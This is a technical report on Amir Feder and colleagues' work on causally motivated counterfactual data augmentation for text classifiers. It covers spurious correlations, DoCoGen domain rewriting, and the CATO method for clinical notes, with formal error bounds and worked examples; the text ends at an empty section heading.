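# Amir Feder's research on causally motivated data augmentation for text classifiers

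## Spurious correlations in text and Feder's early work on them

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to documents, such as a diagnosis to a doctor's note or a positive or negative rating to a product review. It learns from documents whose labels are already known, and it can come to rely on wording that helps predict the label but has nothing to do with what the label means. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, take their main example from hospitals, which often direct patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers. Each caregiver has a style of writing, so a classifier trained on one hospital's notes can learn to recognise the caregiver instead of the illness. It then fails at a hospital that assigns patients to caregivers differently.

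The link between style and illness is a spurious correlation, a relationship between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may change or vanish elsewhere. Suppose one caregiver writes nine in ten of the notes on heart failure and one in ten of all the others. A classifier that recognises only this person's style will be right 90 percent of the time without using any words about the heart. New notes from the same hospital are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data, so testing on them will not expose the fault. Notes from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). If a second hospital divides its patients evenly among caregivers, accuracy there falls to that of a coin toss.

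Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) set two conditions for a spurious correlation in their survey of the field, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. Some factor must be informative about both the text and the label in the training data, and the dependence between that factor and the label must not be guaranteed to hold in general. A link between text and label can therefore differ between sources without being spurious. For example, the word "boring" may count for more in a book review than in a review of a kitchen appliance, but it bears directly on the verdict in both, so it is not spurious under the survey's definition.

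Amir Feder earned his doctorate at the Technion under Roi Reichart, then worked with David Blei at Columbia University and as a visiting researcher at Google, according to a December 2023 colloquium notice from Bar-Ilan University. He is now at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where his doctoral students include Omri Feldman. This report covers his work on rewriting training texts as if an irrelevant attribute, such as the caregiver, had been different, so that a classifier stops relying on it.

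In causal inference, a causal graph uses an arrow from one variable to another to show that the first may cause the second, and a missing arrow means that it does not. In the clinical graph, arrows run into the text $X$ from the diagnosis $Y$ and from the attribute $C$, the caregiver. Another link joins $C$ and $Y$ because the hospital's way of assigning patients correlates them, and this link may change elsewhere. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. Intervening on the caregiver gives the counterfactual text $X(c)$, the note that caregiver $c$ would have written about the same patient in the same condition. A classifier $f$ that ignores the caregiver gives the same answer whoever writes the note, so $f(X(c)) = f(X(c'))$ for every pair of caregivers $c$ and $c'$.

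Nobody observes most of these texts, because usually only one caregiver wrote the note. The missing texts have to be estimated, and adding the estimates to the training set is called counterfactual data augmentation.

In an earlier project, *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) changed how the language model BERT represents texts instead of writing new ones. They gave BERT an additional, adversarial training task, derived from the causal graph, which pushed a chosen concept out of its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents texts. Their main aim was to explain predictions, since comparing those made with and without the concept gives an estimate of how much the concept affected them. They suggested that the by-product, a representation free of the concept, could also reduce unwanted bias.

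### Changing the label or changing the attribute

Researchers use the phrase "counterfactual augmentation" for two different kinds of edit. The better-known kind changes a text until its label changes. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, while keeping each review coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate the reasoning with the word "horror". In classifiers trained on the original reviews, the word was a strong predictor of a negative review, although it names a genre. An editor who makes a negative review of a horror film positive has no reason to delete the word, so it then appears once with each label and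 predicts neither.

This worked well on film reviews. A support vector machine, a simple linear classifier, trained on 3,400 original reviews scored 85.1 percent on other originals and 54.3 percent on revised ones. When half of the training reviews were replaced with revisions, it scored 83.7 percent on originals and 87.3 percent on revised reviews. Kaushik and colleagues also tested five kinds of classifier on text unlike the training data: Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Training on the mixed set gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of originals in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews, for example, rose from 80.0 to 85.1 percent.

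Results on another task were much less encouraging. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa on 8,300 examples, of which 1,700 were originals and the rest crowd-written edits of them. On OOD examples, it did no better than the same model trained on 8,300 unedited examples. It did beat a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped, but no more than ordinary new data. The edits also made the model less robust in one respect. It did worse than either of the models trained without edits on hypotheses ending in the empty phrase "and false is not true".

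Joshi and He (2021) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Several parts of a sentence can usually decide its label, but an editor changes only one of them, which makes all the unchanged parts look spurious, including those that matter. For example, if the premise is that two children are eating a pizza, an editor can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The word "two" then appears under both labels, as "horror" did, so the classifier learns to disregard numbers and fails when a later example changes "two" to "three".

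Joshi and He worked this out in a linear model with robust features, whose relation to the label is stable, and spurious ones. If the edits move all of the robust features to the average of the opposite class, training recovers the ideal classifier, which gives the spurious features zero weight. If the edits move only some of them, the outcome depends on how much of the signal those features carry. With all variances equal to one, and with the means of the robust and of the spurious features each scaled to length one, augmentation does worse than no augmentation whenever

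$$\lVert \mu_{r1} \rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767,$$

where $\mu_{r1}$ is the mean of the edited robust features. Edits that cover less than about three quarters of the robust signal therefore do harm in this model.

Real data showed the same pattern. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on natural language inference examples that had been edited only by inserting words. It scored 79.3 percent on test examples edited the same way but 55.0 percent on edits involving negation, where a model trained on unedited data scored 69.3. Crowd-written edits of all kinds improved out-of-distribution accuracy only while the training set stayed below about 2,000 examples. The edits raised BERT's accuracy by half a point, which was within the noise, and lowered that of RoBERTa, which had seen more text in pretraining, by almost four points. They also strengthened an existing spurious correlation between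 negation words and the contradiction label.

These findings conflict less with the film-review results than they first appear to. The gains of Kaushik and colleagues came from small training sets, and a film review expresses its verdict in many places, so an editor has to change several of them. More varied edits also seem to help. The machine-made revisions in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) were less minimal than the crowd-written ones and gave better sentiment classifiers in most OOD tests. However, a program can change the wrong passage. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) describe a beer review labelled for smell in which the program rewrites the sentence about taste. They reduced such errors by repeating the cycle, each time retraining the component that chooses which passage to edit. They measured success by how well the chosen passages agreed with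 human annotation, not by OOD accuracy.

Feder's approach instead changes the attribute and keeps the label, so a note on heart failure remains a note on heart failure but in another caregiver's style. Joshi and He explain that label-preserving edits keep a model from being sensitive to changes that should not matter, while label-changing edits make it more sensitive to those that should. Incomplete edits also do less harm under Feder's approach. A careless change of style leaves traces of the original caregiver, which makes the augmentation less effective, but it does not put the signs of illness under the wrong label. However, someone has to know in advance which attribute is irrelevant, whereas crowd workers who flip labels never need to name it.

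### DoCoGen

Feder's first full attempt at such rewriting changed the domain of a text (the kind of product or topic it deals with). *DoCoGen* (Calderon, Ben-David, Feder and Reichart, 2022) addresses classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples in one domain and must work in others. The setting differs from the hospital in that all the labelled texts come from a single domain, so the domain itself cannot be correlated with the label among them. But the classifier may rely on words that are linked to the label only in that domain. "Well-paced" praises a film but is of little use in judging an airline, while "excellent" praises both. Training on a film review and its airline version with the same label encourages the classifier to rely on "excellent" instead.

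DoCoGen first scores each word by how specific it is to a domain. From unlabelled texts in $N$ domains it estimates $P(D \mid w)$, the probability that a text containing the word $w$ comes from domain $D$, and computes the affinity

$$\rho(w, D) = P(D \mid w)\left(1 - \frac{H(D \mid w)}{\log N}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the word is spread over the domains. A word equally common in all domains has an affinity of zero, and a word found in only one has an affinity to that domain close to one. The masking score is the word's affinity to the original domain minus its affinity to the target domain, so words that also suit the target domain are less likely to be masked. DoCoGen masks every word whose score exceeds a threshold, then does the same for the remaining two-word and three-word phrases.

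A language model, T5, then fills the gaps using the masked text and an orientation vector, a list of numbers that represents the desired domain. Since nobody has pairs of reviews that differ only in domain, T5 learns to restore each original text from its masked version and the vector of its own domain. Replacing that vector with another domain's produces a counterfactual text.

In the last step, a separate classifier trained on human-written texts predicts the domain of each result, and a filter discards those whose predicted domain is not the target. The filter also removes texts of fewer than four words and texts that share less than a quarter of their words with the original.

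One of the paper's examples rewrites a negative review of a kitchen knife as an electronics review. The buyer found the knife solid and comfortable in the hand, but the blade arrived slightly bent, and the buyer had expected almost perfect condition. The rewrite describes an iPod that is "very easy to use", comfortable in the hand and "slightly flimsy". It is fluent and still negative, but it changes more than the domain. Praise for sturdiness became praise for ease of use, damage on arrival became poor construction, and the knife and its blade both became the iPod. Other rewrites were less faithful. In the film version of an airline review, a passenger's complaint about an uncomfortable seat became a remark that the main role "was well done", which reverses the sentiment of that sentence.

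Calderon and colleagues had five people rate 60 rewrites of 20 reviews to see how common such faults were. The rewrites matched the target domain in 93 percent of cases and scored 4.0 out of 5 for being logical and grammatical, compared with 4.7 for the originals. Raters found the intended sentiment in 80 percent of the rewrites, but they agreed with the recorded labels of the original reviews only 88 percent of the time, so part of the shortfall comes from the original reviews.

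The main experiments covered 98 pairs of source and target domain, 20 in sentiment classification and 78 in predicting what users of a question-and-answer site intend by their messages. The method had access to unlabelled text from the target domain in only some of the experiments. The strongest baseline was usually a network trained to remove information about the domain from its internal representation, but for sentiment in unseen domains it was a method that masks words at random and refills them.

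| Task and measure | Unlabelled target text | Setups | Best baseline | DoCoGen | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | yes | 12 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 1.9 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | no | 8 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 1.3 |
| Intent, F1 score | yes | 30 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 1.6 |
| Intent, F1 score | no | 48 | 73.1 | 74.6 | 1.5 |

The sentiment figures include the filter, but the intent figures leave it out because many intent messages have no clear domain and the filter threw out useful rewrites. The gains are modest but consistent. The figures also leave out PERL, the leading method of the time for the first row, which reached 81.9 with a different underlying model. Combining PERL with DoCoGen gave 82.6. The sentiment classifiers had only 100 labelled reviews to learn from, and the benefit disappeared once a classifier could exceed about 85 percent accuracy without augmentation. Joshi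 and He had found a similar limit for label-changing edits.

The knife review also shows that better language models do not by themselves settle what "all else the same" means. The survey by Feder and colleagues, published in a journal in the same year as DoCoGen, uses this kind of task as its example of a rewrite that even a fluent human would find hard. It also considers changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the place of writing influences what a text is about or only how its author spells. A causal graph has to specify this before anyone edits the text. Feder and colleagues warn that when annotators rely on intuition instead, it is hard to tell what robustness the augmented data can guarantee. Automatic rewriters generally also lacked a formal account of how the texts arose,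 so their output could miss part of the spurious correlation and introduce new ones.

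## Why counterfactual texts remove the spurious correlation

In their 2023 paper, Feder and colleagues give a formal account of how clinical notes arise. To the diagnosis $Y$, the caregiver $C$ and the note $X$ they add $X^*$, the part of the note that carries information about the diagnosis and that the caregiver's style does not affect. Nobody observes $X^*$ separately from the rest of the note, but the model assumes that some function $e$ recovers it exactly, so that $X^* = e(X)$. The joint distribution of the four variables is

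$$P(X \mid X^*, C)\; P(X^* \mid Y)\; P(Y)\; P(C \mid Y).$$

From left to right, the factors describe how each caregiver writes, what signs each illness produces, how common each illness is, and how the hospital assigns patients to caregivers. Only the assignment, $P(C \mid Y)$, may change between training and use. The model therefore covers a family of distributions, one for each way of assigning patients to the $K$ caregivers in the training data.

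One member of this family is the unconfounded distribution $P_\perp$, in which every caregiver is equally likely to write any note, whatever the diagnosis. Lemma 1 of the paper shows that the classifier with the lowest error on $P_\perp$ uses $X^*$ alone, has the same error rate under every assignment of patients, and has the lowest worst-case error of any classifier. Makar, Packer and colleagues had already proved a version of this for two labels and two attribute values in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021).

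Under $P_\perp$ the caregiver is unrelated to the diagnosis, so style adds nothing to what $X^*$ already reveals, and the best classifier can ignore style and use only $X^*$. The error rate of this classifier depends only on the joint distribution of $X^*$ and $Y$, which is $P(X^* \mid Y)P(Y)$. Neither factor changes within the family, so the error rate is the same at every hospital the model covers. Since the family includes $P_\perp$, where no other classifier has a lower error rate, no other classifier can have a lower worst-case error rate.

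Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes on two equally common diagnoses, A and B, written by two caregivers. One caregiver wrote 450 of the 500 notes on A and 50 of the 500 on B, and the other wrote the rest. A classifier that recognises only style scores 90 percent on these notes and 10 percent at a hospital that reverses the assignments. Suppose also that the signs of illness in $X^*$ point to the right diagnosis in 80 percent of notes. When style and signs disagree in the training data, style is right 69 percent of the time, so the most accurate classifier for the first hospital follows style and ignores the signs. The best classifier on $P_\perp$ follows the signs and scores 80 percent everywhere. This more robust classifier is ten points less accurate than the style classifier at the first hospital but 70 points more accurate at the second.

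### Averaging over all styles

The training notes do not come from $P_\perp$, so minimising the error on them finds the wrong classifier. Counterfactual augmentation replaces that error with the average loss over all notes in all $K$ styles, which Feder and colleagues call the counterfactually augmented empirical risk:

$$\hat R_{\text{aug}}(f) = \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\big(f(\hat x_i(c)),\, y_i\big).$$

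Here $N$ is the number of original notes, $\hat x_i(c)$ is the estimated version of note $i$ in the style of caregiver $c$, and $y_i$ is the note's diagnosis. The loss $\ell$ can be one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. If caregiver $c$ wrote note $i$, then $\hat x_i(c)$ is the original note.

If the counterfactual notes are exact, the expected value of this average equals the error on the unconfounded distribution:

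$$R_{\text{aug}}(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X(c)), Y)\big] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y) \mid do(C=c)\big] = R_\perp(f).$$

The expression $do(C=c)$ stands for an intervention that assigns every patient to caregiver $c$. The middle step holds because changing the caregiver does not change the illness, so the original diagnosis is still the correct label for the rewritten note. Averaging over the $K$ interventions then gives each caregiver an equal share of every diagnosis, which is the definition of $P_\perp$.

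In the example, augmentation turns 1,000 notes into 2,000, with 500 for each combination of diagnosis and style. The style-only classifier now scores 50 percent and the classifier that follows the signs still scores 80, so training favours the signs. The added notes contribute knowledge of how the text changes with the caregiver. They do not describe new patients, and Feder and colleagues warn against counting them as ordinary extra data.

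### The cost of reweighting

Reweighting aims at the same distribution without generating any text. It multiplies the loss on each note by

$$w(y,c) = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)},$$

which is small for common combinations of diagnosis and caregiver and large for rare ones. In the example, the 900 notes with the usual pairing get a weight of 0.25/0.45, or 0.56, and the 100 others get 0.25/0.05, or 5. Each group then carries half of the total weight, and the weighted accuracy of the style-only classifier falls to 50 percent, just as it does with augmentation.

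With unlimited data, reweighting produces the same classifier as exact augmentation. With limited data it has high variance, so the result depends heavily on which notes are in the sample, because 100 notes carry as much total weight as the other 900. A standard measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 360, so the weighted notes are about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

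Feder and colleagues express the cost as an upper bound on the error. For a given classifier $f$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\perp(f) \le \hat R_w(f) + \sqrt{\frac{2\, d_2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{d_\infty \log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The first term is the weighted error on the training notes, and the other two account for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The underlying theorem comes from *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010), where $d_2$ is the second moment of the weights (the average of their squares) and $d_\infty$ is the largest weight.

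The formula for $d_2$ printed in the 2023 paper does not match the theorem. Both papers use the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that depends on the order in which they enter. Cortes and colleagues put the target distribution in the numerator and the training distribution in the denominator, while the printed formula has them the other way round:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{y,c} \frac{P(y,c)^2}{P(y)P(c)}}_{\text{as printed}} = 1.64, \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{y,c} \frac{\big(P(y)P(c)\big)^2}{P(y,c)}}_{\text{second moment of the weights}} = 2.78.$$

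The discrepancy grows with the correlation. The table shows this for the example's 1,000 notes and two equally common diagnoses, with different rates of agreement between diagnosis and caregiver.

| Agreement | Notes with the rare pairing | Second moment | Effective sample | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 250 | 1.33 | 750 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 100 | 2.78 | 360 | 1.64 |
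| 99% | 10 | 25.25 | 40 | 1.96 |

In this setting the printed formula never exceeds 2, whereas the second moment grows without limit as the rare pairings disappear. Correcting the order therefore strengthens the case against reweighting. Cortes and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the gap between weighted and true error can be at least as large as a quantity that grows with the second moment, so the problem does not come from a loose upper bound. In one of their simulations, the training data were much less spread out than the test data, and the error after reweighting was still close to 50 percent with 5,000 training examples.

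### What imperfect counterfactuals cost

Lemma 2 of the 2023 paper gives the corresponding bound for augmentation. For a given classifier, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\perp(f) \le \hat R_{\text{aug}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} d_1\big(\hat P_c,\, P(X(c))\big) + \lambda_{\text{aug}}.$$

The first term is the error on the augmented notes. The second accounts for sampling and does not contain the weights or the strength of the correlation. It shrinks as the number of original notes, $N$, grows, rather than with the larger number $NK$. The third term compares $\hat P_c$, the distribution of notes produced for caregiver $c$, with the distribution of notes that $c$ would have written. The distance $d_1$ is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The last term, $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$,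 covers cases in which the rewritten texts look right as a collection but relate to the labels in the wrong way.

Only the first two terms remain when the counterfactuals are exact. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the allowance for sampling in the example is 5.5 percentage points, compared with 14.4 for reweighting. Part of this gap comes from the constants in the two formulas, which would give 5.5 and 8.0 points even if diagnosis and caregiver were unrelated, and the rest comes from the correlation between them.

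Augmentation thus trades variance for bias. The allowance for sampling error shrinks as the number of notes grows, but the error from imperfect counterfactuals does not. With 1,000 notes, augmentation has the better bound if its last two terms total less than about 9 points. With 100,000 notes, that limit falls to 0.8 points. Reweighting should therefore catch up with augmentation when data are plentiful or the rewriting is poor. Feder and colleagues examine this prediction in a simulation.

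Total variation is a strict standard for text. If a language model leaves a stock phrase in every note it rewrites, and no caregiver uses that phrase, the distance is at least 0.5 because half of the augmented notes in each style are rewrites. This is true even if the phrase is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The proof in the paper's appendix actually uses a smaller distance, which counts only differences that could make two of the available classifiers disagree.

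The appendix also defines $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$ differently from the main text. In the main text, it is the extra error on $P_\perp$ from choosing the classifier that is best on the augmented notes instead of the one that is best on $P_\perp$. This extra error is zero when the counterfactuals are exact. In the appendix, $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$ is the error on $P_\perp$ plus the error on the augmented notes, both for the classifier that is best on $P_\perp$. With exact counterfactuals, this sum is twice the lowest achievable error, or 40 points in the example.

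The proof supports the bound only with the appendix's definition of $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$. With the main text's definition, the bound can fail. Suppose a rewriter that knows the diagnosis edits every note so that the signs of illness fit it. In each style, the signs still point to A in half of the notes and to B in the other half, so the distance between the distributions is zero. Predicting the diagnosis from the signs is still the best strategy, so the main text's $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$ is also zero. That strategy now makes no mistakes on the augmented notes, and the bound would limit its true error to 5.5 percent, but its true error is 20 percent. The appendix's definition adds the missing 20 points. The advantage over reweighting therefore holds for exact counterfactuals, where the augmented risk equals $R_\perp$ and no $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$ is needed, but the proved bound for imperfect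 ones is loose.

Both bounds also assume that the classifier is fixed before anyone sees the data, whereas training picks a classifier because it fits the data. Cortes and colleagues extend their bound to a finite set of candidate classifiers by adding the logarithm of the number of candidates to $\log(1/\delta)$. With a million candidates, the allowance becomes 39 points for reweighting and, with the same adjustment, 13 for exact augmentation. Exact augmentation still has the smaller allowance, but a neural network can represent far more than a million classifiers, so the bounds are a better guide to how errors scale than to their size.

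### Where the argument stops

Lemma 1 requires that $X^*$ be recoverable from the note alone. Suppose one caregiver records every fever and another often leaves fevers out. A note that doesn't mention fever is strong evidence that the patient had none if the first caregiver wrote it, but weak evidence if the second did. The best classifier on $P_\perp$ can therefore benefit from recognising the author, and its error can change with how patients are assigned to caregivers.

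The data must also include the attribute. If the ward also affects the text and is correlated with the diagnosis, rewriting notes in another caregiver's style may leave that correlation intact. The attribute also must not cause the label. Feder and colleagues mention hospital readmission as another outcome a classifier might predict from notes, but a caregiver's decisions can affect whether a patient returns. The same patient might then have had a different label under another caregiver, so copying the original label to the rewritten note would be a mistake.

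Even when these conditions hold, the family of distributions includes only the caregivers in the training data. A new hospital employs other people, and a classifier that has learned to ignore the styles of those $K$ caregivers may still change its predictions in response to a new style. Lemma 1 therefore does not guarantee success at other hospitals, where Feder and colleagues test their clinical classifiers.

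### Other causal structures

In the clinical model the label causes the text, but sometimes the text causes the label, as when readers decide from a product review whether to mark it as helpful. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues study both directions in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). They show that a classifier whose answers do not change with the attribute has the lowest worst-case error only under further conditions, mainly that the association is "purely spurious". This means that the rest of the text adds no information about the label beyond what the attribute and the part of the text it does not affect already provide. Reviews can violate this condition. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful, so a classifier that ignores everything enthusiasm affects discards evidence that would be useful in every setting.

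Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, extend the case for augmentation beyond the clinical graph. They identify three families of causal structure in which an attribute can be correlated with the label without causing it. In the first, the label causes the features, such as a text or image. In the second, the features cause the label. In the third, the features include both causes and effects of the label, as a set of medical tests might. In all three, training on the augmented data gives the best invariant classifier if the edits change only what the attribute affects, they cover every value of the attribute, and the association is purely spurious. However, an invariant classifier is not always robust. When the features cause the label and a hidden factor affects both the label and the attribute, there may be no classifier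 that works well everywhere. When the label causes the features, as in the clinical model, an invariant classifier's error can still grow if some diagnoses become more common, but only in proportion to that change.

The main alternative to generating text is to add a penalty to the training objective for relying on the attribute. Makar and colleagues combine reweighting with a penalty on differences between the internal representations of examples with different attribute values, which reduces the variance that reweighting causes. The right penalty depends on the causal graph. Some graphs require predictions to be independent of the attribute overall, others only among examples with the same label. Veitch and colleagues found that the wrong choice could make a classifier more sensitive to the attribute. Even the right penalty constrains only the overall distribution of predictions, so individual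 predictions may still change when the attribute does. Feder, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, choose the penalty for a recommendation system according to whether users believe that an item's description determines its value or the reverse. In their fashion experiment, only the matching penalty still worked when the correlation between colour and choice reversed. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, train classifiers to be calibrated in several domains at once, so that predictions made with 90 percent probability are right 90 percent of the time at every hospital. They prove that this removes all reliance on spurious features for a linear classifier on normally distributed features, but only with more than twice as many domains as spurious features. Augmentation can work with data from a single hospital and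 does not need a different penalty for each graph, but it needs believable counterfactuals.

A more recent analysis suggests that incomplete edits can still be useful. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) considers features that affect an outcome while a hidden factor influences both. It shows that randomly transforming the features without changing their effect on the outcome produces the same data as intervening on the process that generates the features. In a linear model with normally distributed variables, this augmentation brings the estimated effect closer to the truth only if it changes the spurious features, and otherwise does no harm. For rewriting notes, this would mean that a partial change of style is better than none, and that edits unrelated to style do not help with the spurious correlation.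 The result does not carry over directly, because a note does not cause the diagnosis. It also assumes that the transformation leaves the effect on the outcome exactly unchanged, while a language model rewriting a clinical note is likely to achieve this only approximately at best. Akbar and colleagues leave the approximate case to future work.

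## How the counterfactual texts are estimated

Augmentation requires estimating the note that one caregiver would have written about another caregiver's patient. Feder and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong when a model learns a caregiver's style from that caregiver's own notes and applies it to everyone else's. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always writes down the reading, while a colleague rarely does. A model trained only on the first caregiver's notes may treat high blood pressure as part of the style and add false readings to notes about the colleague's patients.

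Language models do make additions of this kind. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), they rewrote patients' accounts of their illness in a clinical voice. In two sets of these accounts, 34 percent of the rewrites stated an age that the patient had not given. The models added a vital sign, lab value or dose in 29 percent of the rewrites in one set and 19 percent in the other.

Feder and colleagues therefore use auxiliary data, $M$, from each patient's health record, such as vital signs, lab results and medications. This data only has to be available during training, because the finished classifier does not need it. If the caregiver would have recorded blood pressure, the rewritten note can give the patient's real reading. A good counterfactual note may thus contain facts missing from the original, provided they are true of the patient.

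### Comparable patients

The auxiliary data must make patients comparable. The formal version of this requirement is the assumption of strong ignorability, whose main part is

$$X(c) \perp C \mid M.$$

In words, among patients with the same auxiliary data, the note that caregiver $c$ would write does not depend on which caregiver the patient actually had. The notes that $c$ did write about patients of one kind then show what $c$ would have written about the others of that kind, and

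$$P(X(c)) = \int P(X \mid C=c, M=m)\, P(M=m)\, dm.$$

The formula mixes caregiver $c$'s notes on each kind of patient in the proportions found across the whole hospital. If 80 percent of this caregiver's patients have high blood pressure but only 20 percent of the hospital's patients do, high readings should appear in 20 percent of the notes in this caregiver's style.

In the simple clinical graph, only the diagnosis links the caregiver to the patient's condition, so $M$ needs to contain only the diagnosis. A real hospital may also send its sickest patients to its most experienced doctors, and notes on those patients will differ regardless of who writes them. $M$ then also has to capture severity, which medications and lab results can help with. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether $M$ captures enough, because nobody observes what a caregiver would have written about another caregiver's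 patients.

The formula also requires overlap, or positivity, which means that every caregiver has seen some patients of every kind: $P(C=c \mid M=m) > 0$ for every $c$ and $m$. The 2023 paper states a weaker condition, $P(m) > 0$, which requires only that every kind of patient occurs, but its argument relies on the stronger one. If a caregiver never treated anyone with kidney failure, matching and reweighting both fail because that caregiver has no notes on such patients to match or give more weight to. A language model would still produce a note if asked, but there would be no real note by that caregiver to check it against.

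Adding detail to $M$ makes ignorability more plausible but overlap less plausible. For example, ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 groups. The clinical experiments use MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, in which each clinician wrote 571 notes on average. Most clinicians cannot have written about every group, so Feder and colleagues match patients whose medications and lab results are similar rather than identical.

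Overlap between the kinds of patients that caregivers see allows a partial check of the rewritten notes. Feder and colleagues suggest comparing notes rewritten in a caregiver's style with that caregiver's real notes on the same kind of patient, using a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. This could expose invented blood-pressure readings if they made high values too common. The test would not detect a rewriter that swapped the findings of two similar patients, because the notes would still look right as a group.

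### Version A: shifting the embedding

The 2023 paper's method, CATO (Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization), has two versions. Version A estimates a note's embedding without generating its text. It relies on the series of notes from a hospital stay. Progress notes record the patient's state during the stay, and a discharge summary, written at the end, describes the whole stay. The classifier uses the discharge summary.

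To estimate the discharge summary that caregiver $c$ would have written for patient $i$, version A takes three steps:

1. Find a comparable patient $j$ whose discharge summary $c$ did write. The two patients must have the same label, the same caregiver at the time of the progress note, and similar medications and lab results.
2. Subtract the embedding of patient $j$'s progress note from the embedding of patient $j$'s discharge summary.
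3. Add this change to the embedding of patient $i$'s progress note.

As a formula, with "pre" marking the progress notes,

$$\hat x_i(c) = x_{i,\text{pre}} + \left(x_j - x_{j,\text{pre}}\right).$$

The embeddings in the clinical experiments have 768 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the embeddings are $(2,1)$ for patient $i$'s progress note, $(3,0)$ for patient $j$'s progress note and $(4,2)$ for patient $j$'s discharge summary. Patient $j$'s embedding changes by $(1,2)$ from the progress note to the discharge summary, so the estimated embedding of a discharge summary for patient $i$ is $(2,1) + (1,2) = (3,3)$. The method adds this vector to the training set with patient $i$'s label.

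The method is a form of difference-in-differences, which economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing changes in places with and without it. Here the "policy" is a change of author. Suppose patient $i$'s real discharge summary, written by the same caregiver as the progress note, has the embedding $(2,2)$. Patient $i$'s embedding therefore changed by $(0,1)$ with the same author, while patient $j$'s changed by $(1,2)$ with a new author. The difference, $(1,1)$, is the estimated effect of having $c$ write the summary, and adding it to $(2,2)$ gives $(3,3)$ again.

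Working with changes, instead of copying patient $j$'s summary, can remove differences between the patients. If patient $j$ has diabetes and patient $i$ does not, both of patient $j$'s notes will probably mention it. Subtracting one note's embedding from the other removes the effect of diabetes, as long as it shifts both embeddings equally.

Subtraction cannot separate the new author's style from the course of the illness, because both change between the progress note and the summary. If patient $j$ recovered while patient $i$ got worse, the estimate for patient $i$ will describe a recovery that never happened. Patient $i$'s real summary is not in the formula, so it cannot correct the error. Version A therefore assumes a constant effect, meaning that patients with the same auxiliary data would have had the same change under the same caregiver.

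$M$ also has to include the label. If patient $j$ had pneumonia and patient $i$ had heart failure, the change could include signs of the lungs clearing, which would then appear in the training set labeled as heart failure. The initial caregiver also has to match, or the change would start from a different style.

### Version B: rewriting the text

Version B produces text by giving a language model the original document, along with examples that have similar auxiliary data and the desired attribute value, and prompting it to rewrite the document in the style of the examples. For a patient with high blood pressure, the examples would be the chosen caregiver's notes on other patients with high blood pressure. These notes show how the caregiver reports a high reading, but the reading itself has to come from the patient's own record because the notes contain only other patients' readings.

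Feder and colleagues applied version B to restaurant reviews, with GPT-4 as the language model and a mention of the food as the attribute. They matched each review to others with the same food and overall ratings but a different value of the attribute. The example prompt in their appendix fits this purpose poorly, because in it they ask GPT-4 what the review would be "if it is given a different rating" and tell it to match the other review's score, without mentioning style. The shared overall rating should keep the label correct, but the two reviews may differ in their ratings for service, noise and ambience, so GPT-4 could change more than the mention of food.

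The main clinical results come from version A, although press coverage describes version B. Patterson (2024), in *Using large language models to accurately analyze doctors' notes*, quotes Wald as saying that the team asks a language model, "How would this note look had Dr. Beth written it?" The picture beside the article shows version A. The difference matters for judging the method because a doctor can spot a missing symptom in version B's rewritten note, but nobody can tell by reading version A's 768 numbers whether they still describe the right patient.

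### Whether a rewrite keeps the facts

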